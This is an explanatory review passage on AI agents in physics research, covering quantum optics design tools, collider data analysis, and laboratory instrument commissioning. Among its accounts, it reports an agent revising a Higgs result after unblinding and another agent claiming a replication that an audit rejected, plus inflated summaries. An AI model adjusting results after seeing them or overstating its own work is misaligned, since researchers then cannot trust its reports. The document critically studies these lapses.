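A weaker version of the recall objection, that agents may have succeeded by combining familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, is harder to dismiss. *DiscoverPhysics* concedes that its worlds are unusual but not novel, and an exponentially fading force, for example, is a standard idea in nuclear physics. Combining familiar ideas is still discovery, and much human research works the same way, but it leaves open whether an agent could form a concept that its training data doesn't contain.

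The failures, however, don't fit the objection very well. Invisible matter detected by its gravitational pull is among the best-known ideas in modern astronomy, so a system that relied on recall should have thought of it. The agents knew the concept, and in at least one run they saw a clear sign that they needed it but explained it away. This looks more like poor scientific method than a limit set by the training data, and newer models and better scaffolds can improve method. None of these studies reports how human physicists would do in the same worlds, so it isn't known whether they would make fewer such mistakes.

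Invented worlds also leave out much of what makes research hard. Like SciExplorer's test systems, they have compact laws, quantities chosen in advance and equipment that never fails. Only LongChang makes the agent find its own question, and even there someone had put in an answer for it to find. None of the studies ran symbolic regression in the worlds with hidden laws, so they don't show whether a specialist tool would have done better. In a real laboratory, researchers can test an agent's predictions against new measurements, but they have no description of the true mechanism to check its explanation against.

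## Quantum optics: agents that call specialist tools

The agents in these simulated worlds had to find unknown laws. Physicists who design quantum optics experiments already know the laws, and the hard part is finding an arrangement of equipment that produces a particular effect. Specialist tools have been good at this for a decade. AI-Mandel, a language-model agent for the field, generates a question and calls a specialist tool to answer it.

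A typical task is to put several photons into an *entangled* state, in which measurements on separate photons agree in ways that no classical theory can explain. The equipment includes crystals that turn laser light into pairs of photons, beam splitters, mirrors and detectors. Each photon carries a value, say 0 or 1, in a property such as its polarisation. One common target is the four-photon GHZ state:

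$$|\text{GHZ}\rangle = \frac{|0000\rangle + |1111\rangle}{\sqrt 2}$$

The photons are in a combination of "all 0" and "all 1", and a measurement finds one or the other with equal probability.

### From random assembly to graphs

MELVIN, which Krenn, Malik and colleagues (2015) described in *Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments*, randomly places optical components in the light's paths. It calculates the resulting state, checks it against the user's criteria, and simplifies and reports any design that passes. For one family of entangled states, there were about $10^{15}$ possible arrangements. In 150 hours on a laptop, MELVIN found 51 designs, each for a different form of entanglement. It could also store a solution as a new component. On a task of moving photons through a cycle of three states, it found nothing in 250 hours without this ability, but with it needed only 90 minutes on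 average. *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (2022), a review, credits MELVIN with a dozen new experiments in laboratories around the world.

Random assembly doesn't show how to fix a failed design, and it can produce working designs so convoluted that physicists needed weeks or months to understand them. In some of MELVIN's designs, they found that the paths of photons from different crystals overlap so that nobody can tell which crystal a photon came from. Physicists developed this into a general technique called *path identity*, which led them to a new way of describing experiments. *Quantum Experiments and Graphs* (2017) set out this approach. A graph here is a set of points, or vertices, joined by lines, or edges.

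| Graph | Experiment |
|---|---|
| Vertex | A photon path that leads to a detector |
| Edge | A source that can emit a pair of photons into two paths |
| Colour of an edge | The values the two photons carry |
| Weight of an edge | The amplitude for emitting that pair |

Consider a setup with four detectors, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and four sources, each of which sends photons to two detectors. The sources *a–b* and *c–d* emit photons with the value 0, and *a–c* and *b–d* emit photons with the value 1. The physicist keeps only the runs in which two sources fire and every detector receives one photon. If *a–b* and *c–d* fire, the result is 0000. If *a–c* and *b–d* fire, it is 1111. If *a–b* and *a–c* fire, two photons reach *a* and none reaches *d*, so the run doesn't count. Nothing reveals which of the two valid combinations occurred, so the state is a superposition of both, called the GHZ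 state. If the detectors are drawn as vertices and the sources as edges, each valid combination is a *perfect matching*, a set of edges that touches every vertex exactly once. Each perfect matching contributes one term to the quantum state, with an amplitude equal to the product of its edge weights.

Krenn, Kottmann and colleagues (2020) built a search program, THESEUS, on this description in *Conceptual understanding through efficient inverse-design of quantum optical experiments*. THESEUS starts with every possible edge, 24 of them for four photons with two values each, and adjusts the weights $\omega$ to minimise

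$$L = 1 - F + \alpha\,(|\omega_1| + |\omega_2| + \dots)$$

The fidelity $F$ measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the state matches the target. The other term is the same kind of penalty that SINDy uses to keep its formulas short. After each successful fit, THESEUS removes an edge and refits the rest, until it can't remove any more.

Suppose only the four correct edges remain, three with a weight of 1 and one with a weight of 0.5. The two terms then have amplitudes of 1 and 0.5, so $F = (1 + 0.5)^2 / (2 \times 1.25) = 0.90$. Raising the last weight to 0.6 gives 0.94. THESEUS can calculate the slope of $F$ with respect to every weight at once and use it to choose which way to change each one, whereas MELVIN could only try another arrangement. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Quantum Technologies* (2022), a review, explains that the graph turns a search space that is in principle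 infinite into a finite one with continuous parameters.

THESEUS was much faster than earlier programs. On a benchmark of 81 entangled states, it found 51 in under 15 minutes and 76 within two hours, while MELVIN's method had taken 150 hours to find 51. A program that used reinforcement learning had found 17, at about MELVIN's speed, and THESEUS matched that number in two seconds. For one photonic logic gate, THESEUS took one second to find a simpler design than an earlier search had found with 150,000 hours of processor time. Adding a learning algorithm made little difference by comparison, so most of the speedup came from the graph.

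The graph also made the results interpretable. Graph theory shows, for example, that six photons that can each take three values can't form a perfect GHZ state without extra photons, because an unwanted fourth perfect matching always appears. THESEUS found a workaround that gives the three wanted terms an amplitude of $\omega$ and the unwanted one $\omega^3$. The fidelity is then $3/(3+\omega^4)$, or 0.997 for $\omega = 0.3$, but fewer runs succeed. Krenn and colleagues could extend the idea to more photons by looking at the graph, without further computing.

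*Digital Discovery of 100 diverse Quantum Experiments with PyTheus* (Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues, 2022) introduced PyTheus, a faster, open-source successor that handles more kinds of task. The user writes an instruction file with the target, the available sources and detectors, and any forbidden connections. To design a logic gate, the user makes the target a state that pairs every input with its correct output. To entangle two photons that have never met, the user forbids an edge between them. PyTheus produced 100 new designs, including a way to entangle such photons without the joint measurement that the standard method requires. Physicists fully validated that design by demonstrating it in a laboratory in 2024.

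PyTheus also has limits. It can only design what a graph can describe, and the number of perfect matchings grows rapidly with the number of photons. With every edge present and two values per photon, a graph has 48 perfect matchings for four photons and about 43 million for twelve. Specialist methods are also still developing. *Bottom-Up Design of Quantum Optical Experiments Using Discrete Generative Models* (2026) applies generative models to the same kinds of target and looks for gates that need fewer extra photons.

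### AI-Mandel: a language model asks the questions

With PyTheus, people still decide what to look for. In November 2025, Arlt, Gu and Krenn (2025) gave that job to a language model in *Towards autonomous quantum physics research using LLM agents*. Their system, AI-Mandel, has no goal beyond finding interesting ideas in quantum physics. It is a specialist agent, with several roles that all run on OpenAI's o4-mini:

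1. The *Researcher* receives three randomly chosen abstracts, the PyTheus documentation, and two concepts that a forecasting program expects to be fruitful in combination. It can search the literature, and then it drafts three ideas and picks one.
2. The *Novelty Supervisor* compares the idea with AI-Mandel's earlier ones and with published PyTheus designs, and returns it if it is too similar.
3. The *Judge* decides whether PyTheus could carry it out.
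4. The *Expert* turns an accepted idea into an instruction file, runs PyTheus, and corrects the file if an error comes back.

A *Mediator* steps in when the conversation gets stuck. No role examines the physics of the finished design. People do that.

AI-Mandel accepted 187 ideas and made 804 attempts to implement them, of which 739 succeeded. It implemented 184 of the ideas (98 percent) at least once. This rate measures how well the agent translates its ideas into PyTheus tasks, and a pointless idea can pass. Arlt and colleagues went through the 184 implemented ideas, selected the seven they found most interesting, and developed two of them into papers. They think many of the others could also become papers.

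The first of these papers is *Automated discovery of high-dimensional multipartite entanglement with photons that never interacted*, by Arlt, Krenn and Gu (2025). AI-Mandel had proposed extending the technique from the 2024 experiment to *logical qubits*, units of quantum information spread over several photons so that errors can be detected. In the resulting design, two groups of four photons become entangled although no photon in one group has ever interacted with a photon in the other. According to the paper, AI-Mandel conceived the initial direction, PyTheus found the designs, and the researchers interpreted them, validated the mechanism and generalised it to a family of states.

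AI-Mandel's summary of the idea shows why that human work was necessary. It lists all eight terms of the target state correctly, but it describes a joint measurement at intermediate stations, which the published design doesn't need. It also calls the result fault-tolerant, although this code can only detect errors.

The second paper grew out of a scheme for swapping the states of two distant qubits. While analysing the design, Arlt and colleagues discovered by accident that one part of it was a new variant of quantum teleportation, which AI-Mandel had not recognised. Another of the seven selected ideas was to send a quantum state around a ring of stations so that it picks up a phase. PyTheus ran successfully, but the idea still lacks the ingredient that would guarantee this effect.

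The evidence has two main weaknesses. The people who chose the best ideas had also built the system, and Krenn had worked on its specialist predecessors. Nobody tested the same model with the same literature but without PyTheus, so it isn't known how much the tool improved the ideas. PyTheus clearly did add a concrete design for each idea, which a physicist could check.

### Anubuddhi: an agent that writes its own simulations

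Rithvik (2025) took a different approach with *Anubuddhi*, an agent released in December 2025. The user types a request such as "Design a Hong-Ou-Mandel interferometer", and the agent lays out an optical table using a library of more than 50 components and earlier designs that users approved. It then writes a simulation to check the layout. Rithvik tested it on 13 well-known experiments, so the results are little evidence of whether it can discover new ones.

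Anubuddhi simulated each experiment in two ways, once with a required framework that describes light as fixed numbers of photons and once with any Python code it chose to write. A generalist's freedom to choose the mathematics was an advantage here, since the free-form code matched the design better in 11 of the 13 experiments. In the Hong–Ou–Mandel experiment, for instance, two identical photons leave a beam splitter together only if they arrive at the same time, and the required framework doesn't represent arrival times.

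However, a language model did the scoring, and it judged whether the simulation represented the design, not whether the numbers were right. One photon source scored 9 out of 10 even though its simulated output was 10,000 to 100,000 times too high. In another experiment, a laser is supposed to make an opaque rubidium vapour transparent. Anubuddhi's simulation used about 16,000 atoms per cubic centimetre instead of about 100 billion, so the vapour was already 99.97 percent transparent without the laser.

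The rubidium simulation used QuTiP, an established and validated library for quantum physics, and the equations were correct, but the answer was meaningless because the agent had given it a wrong number. Rithvik recommends that an expert review all numerical predictions before anyone builds the experiment.

### A fast substitute for a slow simulator

The design of gravitational-wave detectors gives a measured example of how much time a specialist tool can save. These detectors use laser light to sense tiny stretches of space. Finesse, the standard simulator, calculates the smallest stretch a given design could detect. At each step in improving a design with 169 adjustable parameters, an optimiser has to run Finesse once on the current design and once more with each parameter slightly changed. At about 1.2 seconds per run, each step takes more than three minutes.

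In *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network, called a *surrogate*, to imitate Finesse. Their program, SPROUT, trains the surrogate on a million random designs. Then, in each of five rounds, it uses the surrogate to produce better designs, checks them with Finesse, and adds the results to the training data. With the surrogate, one optimisation step for 20,000 designs takes less than 0.3 seconds.

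In the table, a lower figure means a more sensitive detector:

| Adjustable parameters | Best design from Finesse alone, after 5 days ($10^{-24}$) | Best design from SPROUT ($10^{-24}$) | SPROUT's total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2.25 | 10.7 | 9 hours |
| 85 | 2,850 | 7.56 | 16 hours |
| 169 | 1,680 | 7.92 | 26 hours |

On the largest design, SPROUT took about seven and a half hours to pass a level that the direct optimiser never reached. On the smallest, the direct optimiser ended up almost five times better, so the surrogate helps only when simulation is the bottleneck. SPROUT also used graphics processors in addition to the same 256 processor cores. The designs were simplified, and each size needed its own training. No language-model agent was involved, but one that could call such a surrogate could test thousands of ideas in the time a single Finesse step takes.

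### The argument for specialisation

Two essays make a general case for specialization. Wagen, in *Tool Use and "AI Scientists"*, argues that agents should keep using dedicated scientific software indefinitely. Le Dall (2025), in *The case for specialization*, goes further and argues that the language models themselves should be specialists. Both have a stake in the debate. Wagen works on chemistry simulation tools at Rowan and admits bias, while Le Dall's organisation, FirstPrinciples, is building an "AI Physicist".

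Le Dall argues that species and researchers specialise because finite resources keep them from being good at everything, and that an AI model is finite too, however large. This is the essay's weakest premise, because it doesn't say where the limit lies, and a finite model may still have ample room for physics. Le Dall also concedes that too much specialisation does harm, and plans to have several specialised models debate. A more useful point is that agents built on a single language model share its faults. In AI-Mandel, for example, the Researcher and the two roles that check its ideas all use o4-mini.

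Wagen's first premise is that tools store expertise. To simulate a drug molecule bound to a protein, an agent must decide where to add missing hydrogen atoms, how to approximate the forces, how long to let the system settle, and much else. Current models can often work all this out, but it takes time and money, and the errors add up. A project with five such steps succeeds 59 percent of the time if each step succeeds 90 percent of the time, and 95 percent of the time if each step succeeds 99 percent of the time.

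Validated tools also provide a check from outside the model. An agent may conclude that a molecule fits into a pocket of a protein, and a docking program, which tries to place it there, can show that it doesn't. The program's results are reproducible, and the list of tool calls gives scientists a record of what the agent did. The check is reliable as long as the tool suits the question and the inputs are right. Wagen notes that docking is poor at predicting how strongly a molecule binds, and Anubuddhi's rubidium vapour case shows the effect of a wrong input.

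The last premise is that specialist tools need less computation per run. A language model can do arithmetic, but a calculator does it with almost no computation, and a specialist program has the same advantage in predicting a molecule's spectrum. SPROUT's 20,000 designs in a fraction of a second are an even stronger example. This premise seems likely to hold however much language models improve, because a better model can also call a less demanding program when one is enough.

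These premises support giving agents specialist tools, but they don't show that the agent itself needs to be a specialist, because a generalist can call the same tools or write its own. SciExplorer wrote its own symbolic regression, and a current coding agent could probably program something like PyTheus if someone gave it the table of graphs and experiments above. Coming up with that table is harder. As with the reformulated uncertainty inequality, the big gain came from a better description of the problem, and no study has tested whether an agent would have found this description.

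### Agents in computational chemistry

Computational chemistry, which predicts the behaviour of molecules and materials from physics, is a good test of the part of the reply about calling tools. *Science Done on a Machine by a Machine* (Dral, Nawaz and Ullah, 2026) surveys 61 agents for computational chemistry, of which four appeared in 2024, 17 in 2025 and 40 in 2026 up to 8 August. The early ones were specialist agents that chose from a fixed set of functions. Later ones increasingly write their own code or use *skills*, which are written procedures that an agent looks up when it needs them.

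Dral and colleagues conclude that the specialist agents are turning into collections of vetted skills for general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Many members of their own research groups already prefer the general agents. Dral co-founded the company behind Protomia, one of the surveyed systems, so this conclusion goes somewhat against Dral's commercial interest. The conclusion supports the reply only in part, because specialist knowledge remains in the system. The general agents still run established chemistry software, and experts still write and validate the skills, which any agent can use.

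Good tools also don't make an agent good at planning. Aitomia, a first-generation agent from Dral's group, succeeded in 99.6 percent of single calculations, but its success rate fell to 70.9 percent and then to 45.6 percent as it had to make more of the decisions itself. Newer systems are more capable. Of the 61 systems, 27 had demonstrated only single calculations and 29 had carried out whole computational experiments. A few had gone from a question to a written paper, and none had run a research campaign of several connected studies.

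Cost is harder to judge because most of the surveyed papers report it for neither the language model nor the simulations. Dral and colleagues expect agents to make computing more of a bottleneck, since an agent runs more calculations than a person would and quickly repeats the ones that fail. Their group saves money by using an openly available model on local computers for routine work and calling a leading commercial model only for critical steps.

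Even quality can be hard to establish. One system, AICC, carried out the extra calculations that referees had requested for five published papers. Two language models graded its reports, and one scored them above the original authors' work while the other scored them below it.

The survey is based on what papers report, and nobody has yet run the decisive experiment. Dral and colleagues propose giving a specialist agent and a general coding agent without any chemistry skills the same tasks, language model, software and budget, and repeating each run. They don't assume the specialist would do better, because its built-in workflows might steer it towards an unsuitable method.

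## Particle physics and laboratory work: when the simulator is missing or incomplete

In most of the cases so far, the agent's experiments were computer programs. Real instruments make the work harder. Suppose the owners of the lopsided reactor put twenty real thermometers in the tube, and each reading is wrong by about a degree at random. Averaging 100 readings cuts this *noise* to about a tenth of a degree. But if all the thermometers on one side read two degrees high, their average is off by the same amount, no matter how many readings the agent takes. Physicists call this a *systematic error*.

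A systematic error can make a good experiment give the wrong answer. The run with hot, unreactive gas was meant to distinguish between two causes, since a side that stayed warm would suggest faulty cooling. But bad thermometers make one side look warm even if the cooling is perfect. The fault is in the procedure, and an agent that trusts its readings will blame the wrong part of the reactor. Real runs also take hours and use up material, and nobody knows the true answer, so the agent can't be scored against it.

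This problem is extreme in particle physics, where researchers never see a Higgs boson, only the traces its decay products leave in a detector. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich, 2026), a review of verification in fundamental physics, describes the long chain of random steps between a theory and a measurement, from the collision through the resulting spray of particles to the detector's response. No usable formula gives the probability of a particular reading, so physicists simulate millions of collisions and compare them with real ones. The simulator is therefore part of the measurement, and its mistakes can end up in the result.

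### A coding agent analyses collider data

In *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026) gave this kind of work to the coding agent Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.8. The data were real but old, and came from the public archives of ALEPH and DELPHI, two detectors at CERN's former Large Electron–Positron collider, and of CMS, a detector at its successor, the Large Hadron Collider. The paper first appeared in March 2026, and the results below are from its June revision.

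Each analysis began with a short prompt that stated what to measure and where the data were. The agent had to decide which collisions to keep, estimate the *background* (other processes that look like the one of interest), work out the uncertainties, fit the data and write a report. Moreno and colleagues call their scaffold Just Furnish Context, or JFC. It gives the agent a description of how a large physics collaboration carries out an analysis, a list of the field's conventions and a required set of software. For the ALEPH analyses, the agent also had a searchable library of the experiment's papers and theses. JFC doesn't include a finished analysis to adapt. It lies between a generalist and a specialist agent, since people specified the field's general method but not the plan for any one measurement.

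Other copies of the model review each stage. One sees only the prompt and the work, so that JFC's checklists don't influence its judgement. Another runs automatic checks for impossible values, such as a negative number of events, and the agent that rules on objections can't dismiss what these checks find.

The main human step in JFC is part of *blinding*, the practice of hiding the decisive data until the analysis method is fixed. Without it, physicists might stop adjusting the method once the result looks right. JFC's agents work first with simulated data and then with a random tenth of the real data. A physicist then reads the draft report and approves it, asks for changes or stops the analysis. The agents analyse the full data only after approval.

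An analysis took roughly ten hours on a subscription that costs about $200 a month. According to Moreno and colleagues, an analysis typically takes a student or postdoc years. The two times aren't fully comparable, because the ten hours don't include the thorough human checking that a publishable result needs.

### How the measurements compared with published ones

Five analyses of ALEPH data and one of CMS data produced nine numbers that have published counterparts. Moreno and colleagues compare them using the *pull*, the difference between the two values divided by their combined uncertainty:

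$$\text{pull} = \frac{x_{\text{agent}} - x_{\text{published}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{agent}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{published}}^2}}$$

If both uncertainties are right, about 95 percent of pulls should lie between −2 and 2. Six of the nine comparisons are as follows:

| Quantity | Published value | Agent's value | Pull | Agent's uncertainty relative to the published one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass of the Z boson (GeV) | 91.1885 ± 0.0031 | 91.164 ± 0.040 | −0.6 | 13 times |
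| Width of the Z boson (GeV) | 2.4951 ± 0.0043 | 2.451 ± 0.012 | −3.4 | 3 times |
| Number of light neutrino types | 2.984 ± 0.008 | 2.86 ± 0.17 | −0.7 | 21 times |
| Share of the Z's quark decays that give bottom quarks | 0.2158 ± 0.0014 | 0.214 ± 0.023 | −0.1 | 16 times |
| Strength of the strong force | 0.1180 ± 0.0009 | 0.106 ± 0.020 | −0.6 | 22 times |
| Rate of Higgs decays to tau particles (theory = 1) | 1.01 ± 0.41 | 1.20 ± 1.13 | +0.2 | 3 times |

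Eight of the nine pulls are between −2 and 2, but large uncertainties make agreement easy. If the agent had claimed the published precision for the mass of the Z boson, its value would have been more than five combined uncertainties from the published one. The agent's results were less precise than the published ones partly because the public archives lack some of the calibrations and the CMS sample covers only some of the collisions.

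The width of the Z boson is the clear failure, and it shows how a systematic error works. Physicists at the collider varied the beam energy and counted collisions. The count peaks at the mass of the Z, and the width of the peak shows how quickly the particle decays. In simplified form, at a distance $d$ from the centre of a peak of width $\Gamma$, the count is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1 + 4d^2/\Gamma^2}$$

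At $d = \Gamma/2$ the count is half its maximum. If the analysis loses 1.8 percent of the events there but none at the centre, the fitted width comes out about 1.8 percent too small, which matches the agent's error. More data would only have made the agent more confident in the wrong width. In its report, the agent traced the problem to an efficiency that varied with energy, but it hadn't fully corrected for this. Moreno and colleagues found that, across the analyses, the agent often identified a fault correctly but didn't fix it.

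The agent also tended to discard too many events, which is a less serious fault. Grosso and colleagues distinguish methods that waste information from methods that bias the answer. If a filter keeps 600 of 1,000 decays, the analyst can still recover the right total by dividing 600 by the filter's efficiency, 0.6. If a faulty simulation puts the efficiency at 0.8, the analyst gets 750 instead of 1,000.

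The Higgs analysis raises a different concern, because the agent corrected it after seeing the result, which is what blinding is meant to prevent. The agent first got 0.34 ± 1.20 from the full data. It then found that it had given the background from top quarks an arbitrary uncertainty of 35 percent, although it had already measured that background separately. Using the measurement makes sense, and it moved the result to 1.20 ± 1.13, close to the theory's prediction of 1. Neither result can distinguish the predicted rate from no such decays.

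Moreno and colleagues also report that rebuilding the Higgs fit in CMS's own statistics program gave almost identical results. This confirms the calculation but not the choices behind it, because both versions used the same events and the same background estimates. The agent's first test of how well its model fitted the data was faulty, giving nearly perfect scores to every fit. The agent later replaced it with a standard test, which the Higgs fit only narrowly passed.

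The recall objection applies here as well. The published values were probably in the model's training data, and the ALEPH papers were in its library, so the agent could have steered its results towards those values. It got the Z width wrong, which is some evidence that it didn't. A measurement that nobody had published is a better test, and one of the six was of this kind.

This measurement is the *Lund jet plane*, a map of the particles a quark emits as it leaves a collision, arranged by the angle and sideways momentum of each emission. Physicists had measured it in proton collisions but never in electron-positron collisions. The agent analyzed 1.3 million Z decays and found an average of 4.751 ± 0.224 emissions in each half of a collision. Random error contributes only ±0.0014 to the uncertainty, and nearly all the rest is systematic.

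The largest systematic uncertainty comes from an incomplete simulator. To correct for what the detector missed or mismeasured, the agent needed simulated collisions that included ALEPH's response, and only one such sample was available. Physicists normally repeat the correction with a different simulation to see how much the answer changes, but the agent had to estimate the effect indirectly. The agent's first draft also claimed that the data ruled out modern simulation programs. A reviewing agent found that the draft had oversimplified how the uncertainties were related, and the revised report drops the claim.

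Moreno and colleagues call this a candidate measurement and ask other physicists to check it. They believe it is the first new measurement in particle physics made autonomously by an AI agent. The agent carried out the analysis, but the idea came from people. The prompt specified the quantity, the algorithm for tracing the emissions and the coordinates of the map, and included a statement that the measurement would be a first.

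Single runs don't show how often such an agent succeeds. Moreno and colleagues repeated only the Higgs analysis, once with GPT-5.5 and once with Claude Fable 5, and got different but compatible values, one of them negative. They cite *Collider-Bench*, a benchmark in which agents use simulation to reproduce published searches for new particles. No agent reliably beat the baseline, which had a physicist in the loop.

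### GRACE: designing detectors in simulation

Hill and Ryoo (2026), in *GRACE*, describe a specialist agent for particle physics that designs detectors instead of analysing their data. Given a description or a published paper, GRACE builds a simplified simulation of the experiment, changes the detector's shape, materials or configuration, and calculates whether the changes would improve its performance. The language model writes its own plan, but people fixed the eight core tools, the three basic detector shapes and the four levels of simulation. The most detailed level needs 500 times as much computation as the least demanding one, so GRACE starts with the least demanding and moves up only when the task requires it.

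GRACE checks its results against textbook physics. For example, a simulated detector can't register more photons than were produced, and GRACE flags any light output that differs from the expected value by more than a factor of two. These checks catch badly wrong simulations, but they can't catch a plausible one that leaves out something important, such as a sensor losing sensitivity over the years.

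Hill and Ryoo tested GRACE on past experiments, and some of its suggestions matched upgrades that physicists already considered priorities. To prevent hindsight, GRACE takes the design from a paper but not the published performance. However, the language model could still draw on what it learned about later detectors during training, so the match may partly be recall. JFC and GRACE do different jobs, so their results don't show which system is better designed. JFC must account for how the real detector behaved, while all of GRACE's evidence comes from simulations.

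### A new use for scattered light

In *Socratic agents for autonomous scientific discovery in high-dimensional physical systems*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe AHOIS, an agent system for optics that ran experiments on real apparatus. They connected it to a *multimode fibre*, a glass fibre in which light takes thousands of paths at once. The paths interfere, so an image sent through the fibre comes out as a pattern of bright and dark speckles. The pattern also changes when the equipment drifts, so a change may come from the object, the fibre, the camera or a mistake in the procedure.

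AHOIS divides the work among five agents. One proposes hypotheses and experiments, one operates the equipment, one checks the incoming data for faults such as overexposed frames, and one builds models. The fifth is a critic that may only ask questions. It asks what the other agents have measured, what they have assumed, and which observation would prove them wrong. A scientist supervises and can veto or correct plans at set points.

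Zeng and colleagues asked AHOIS what else the apparatus could do, without suggesting an application. It proposed that the light scattered back from an object, normally a nuisance, could identify the object without forming an image. The critic asked whether the signal might only follow the total amount of light. AHOIS responded by setting three conditions: different objects had to give different readings, the readings had to vary in many independent ways, and they had to use a good part of the detector's range.

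AHOIS then used four spots of light at a time to scan pictures of handwritten digits and clothing, taking 256 readings per picture. The readings met all three conditions. A small neural network trained on them recognised 77 percent of the digits and 83 percent of the clothing. Each set has ten classes, so guessing would get about 10 percent right.

The readings clearly contain information about the objects, but the tests don't show that this information comes from interference. AHOIS proposed that the fibre acts as a random interference encoder. But a scan with four moving spots would give a coarse, blurred picture of the object even without interference, and a neural network could probably recognise many digits from that. Meeting the three conditions doesn't show that interference is responsible either, since pure noise could meet them. Repeating the scan with light that doesn't interfere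 would distinguish between the two explanations.

Another AHOIS result depends less on the explanation. The system proposed scanning the whole scene coarsely, then adding detail only where something interesting appeared. This produced 48.5 recognisable images per second, compared with 0.47 for a full scan. The fastest setting reached 135 images per second, but AHOIS couldn't recognise anything in them.

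AHOIS also adapted a published imaging method to the local equipment in 38 recorded steps. It tested the procedure on a small scale and wrote the software that reconstructs the images. Researchers then followed this procedure to collect most of the training data. In an ablation, the questioning critic improved plans more than a general reviewer or a critic that could suggest answers did. These comparisons rely partly on scores for explanation quality, and an explanation can be complete and consistent but wrong.

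### Commissioning a spectrometer

*Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (Reed, Daly and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to get an uncalibrated nuclear magnetic resonance spectrometer working in a physics laboratory. Such spectrometers measure the radio frequency at which atomic nuclei respond in a magnetic field. This one detects the signal using defects in a diamond, and its sample was less than a nanolitre of water.

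The researchers supplied the order of eight calibration steps and the safety limits, but no experimental settings. The agent had to find the magnetic field, the resonance frequencies and the length and timing of the pulses. Before each experiment, an ordinary program rejected any request that left out a setting or exceeded a limit. The agent ran 151 experiments in 20.8 hours without supervision, and its first scored measurement came after 3.2 hours. An expert needs about ten hours of concentrated work to set up the same instrument.

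The evaluator, which the agent couldn't change, guarded against overconfidence. It split each measurement into $n$ blocks and calculated the uncertainty of the frequency as

$$\sigma = \frac{\max(e, s)}{\sqrt n}$$

where $e$ is the error expected from noise and $s$ is the scatter actually observed between blocks. In the final configuration, $e$ averaged 3.0 Hz and $s$ averaged 4.5 Hz. With nine blocks, noise alone would suggest an uncertainty of 1.0 Hz, but the formula gives 1.5. The extra scatter came from drift, which limited 25 of the 34 scored measurements.

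The drift was also a scientific problem that the agent couldn't solve. After a pause of half an hour or more in *pumping*, a step that strengthens the signal, the measured frequency was 32 to 36 Hz higher. The agent suspected that pumping changed the magnetic field and spent most of the last five hours testing this, but didn't get a clear answer. A ten-minute run had a precision of about 1 Hz, but the measured frequency wasn't that stable over the whole day.

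A separate audit recalculated all 34 scores from the raw data. It confirmed the best result, an uncertainty of 0.97 Hz, but rejected the agent's claim to have replicated it. The agent had made ten measurements with the same settings, and their median uncertainty was 1.47 Hz. The audit also found that the agent had stopped increasing one time interval while the results were still improving, with 15 hours of its budget left.

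The audit and the fixed evaluator belong to PhysKit, a set of written procedures and programs that Reed and colleagues built around ten principles for research with agents. For example, every reported number must come from rerunnable code, and the agent that checks a result must not see the reasoning behind it. They have not yet measured how much PhysKit improves an agent's work. Even with these procedures, they found that human checking had generally replaced technical work as the slowest part of a project.

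### Fitting real data without a known answer

Another of their projects resembles SciExplorer's task, except that nobody knows the right answer. Certain defects in the crystal boron nitride glow under laser light, and physicists explain the glow with a model of the defect's energy levels. An agent running on GPT-6 Astra fitted 101 models to measurements at five laser powers. Extra levels almost always improve a fit, so the agent also refitted promising models with one power left out and tested how well they predicted the measurements at that power. Six times, it passed over the best-fitting model so far, in five cases because that model predicted the left-out measurements worse.

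The model it chose has eleven levels and a fitting error of 0.83, against 2.13 for the group's published nine-level model. But a family of fourteen-level models, with errors of 1.00 to 1.10, predicted the missing data better and agrees more closely with theory. The existing measurements aren't enough to determine which is right. New experiments with very bright laser light or longer dark intervals could decide between them, because the models' predictions differ under those conditions.

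### How far simulated results carry over

The spectrometer project supports Nägele and Marquardt's view that an agent can move easily from a simulator to real apparatus when software already controls the experiment. The agent chose settings, ran measurements and interpreted them without a human operator. High scores in a simulator transfer less readily to real apparatus, as another of Reed and colleagues' projects shows.

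The task was to find a sequence of pulses that keeps a group of quantum spins in step. The evaluator simulated three identical spins and scored each sequence by

$$R = -\ln(1 - F)$$

where $F$ measures how closely the spins return to their starting state. The best sequence scored 19.49, which means an error of $e^{-19.49}$, or about 3 in a billion. This was 753 times smaller than the error of the best published sequence used for comparison. A second sequence scored 16.17, which means an error 28 times larger than the winner's.

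In a real material, each spin sits in a slightly different field. When Reed and colleagues added such random differences to the simulation, the winner fell behind the published sequence even at modest levels. The second sequence stayed ahead at every level they tried, and over most of that range its error was 15 to 27 times smaller than the published sequence's. Earlier results, which the agent reported, were a warning sign, because the winner had beaten the second sequence in only 2 of 23 tests with other imperfections.

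A better simulator can therefore correct a misleading score, but only if someone knows which imperfections to include. Here, physicists knew from earlier work that the fields vary. In the spectrometer experiment, nobody had predicted exactly how the signal would drift, so no simulation would have prepared the agent for it. Neither pulse sequence has been tested in a laboratory yet.

### What a trustworthy claim needs

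Grosso and colleagues point out that physics has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean, which lets an agent try wild ideas and lose only time. The correctness of a physics analysis is probabilistic, depends on the subject, and sometimes becomes clear only in hindsight.

The first recommended safeguard is to let agents develop and tune an analysis only on simulated data, and to keep the real data for the final test. Otherwise an agent can fit its method to chance fluctuations in the real data. The risk grows with the number of things the agent tries. An upward fluctuation of at least three standard deviations occurs by chance about once in 740 tests, so an agent that looks in 100 independent places has a 13 percent chance of finding at least one. A pattern found this way is a reasonable hypothesis, but it needs a test on new data or a correction for all the places searched.

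Physicists check simulations against real data from *control regions*, where they expect little or none of the signal they are looking for, and include any remaining disagreement in the final uncertainty. The right answer is known in a simulation, but the simulation may not resemble reality, and using a control region means assuming that it behaves like the region they care about. Grosso and colleagues therefore want several different kinds of check. For a discovery, they require that others can reproduce it, that independent work confirms it and that it survives reasonable changes of method.

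By these standards, the Lund jet plane measurement is a good candidate but not yet an established result. The agent kept to one method after unblinding and tested several variations of it, and its code and data are public. But rerunning the code would repeat any mistake in it. An independent analysis of the ALEPH data would be a better check, and a measurement from another detector would be better still. DELPHI recorded the same kind of collisions with different equipment, so an error peculiar to ALEPH shouldn't appear in its data. Moreno and colleagues ran a DELPHI version with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, but they don't present its numbers as a result.

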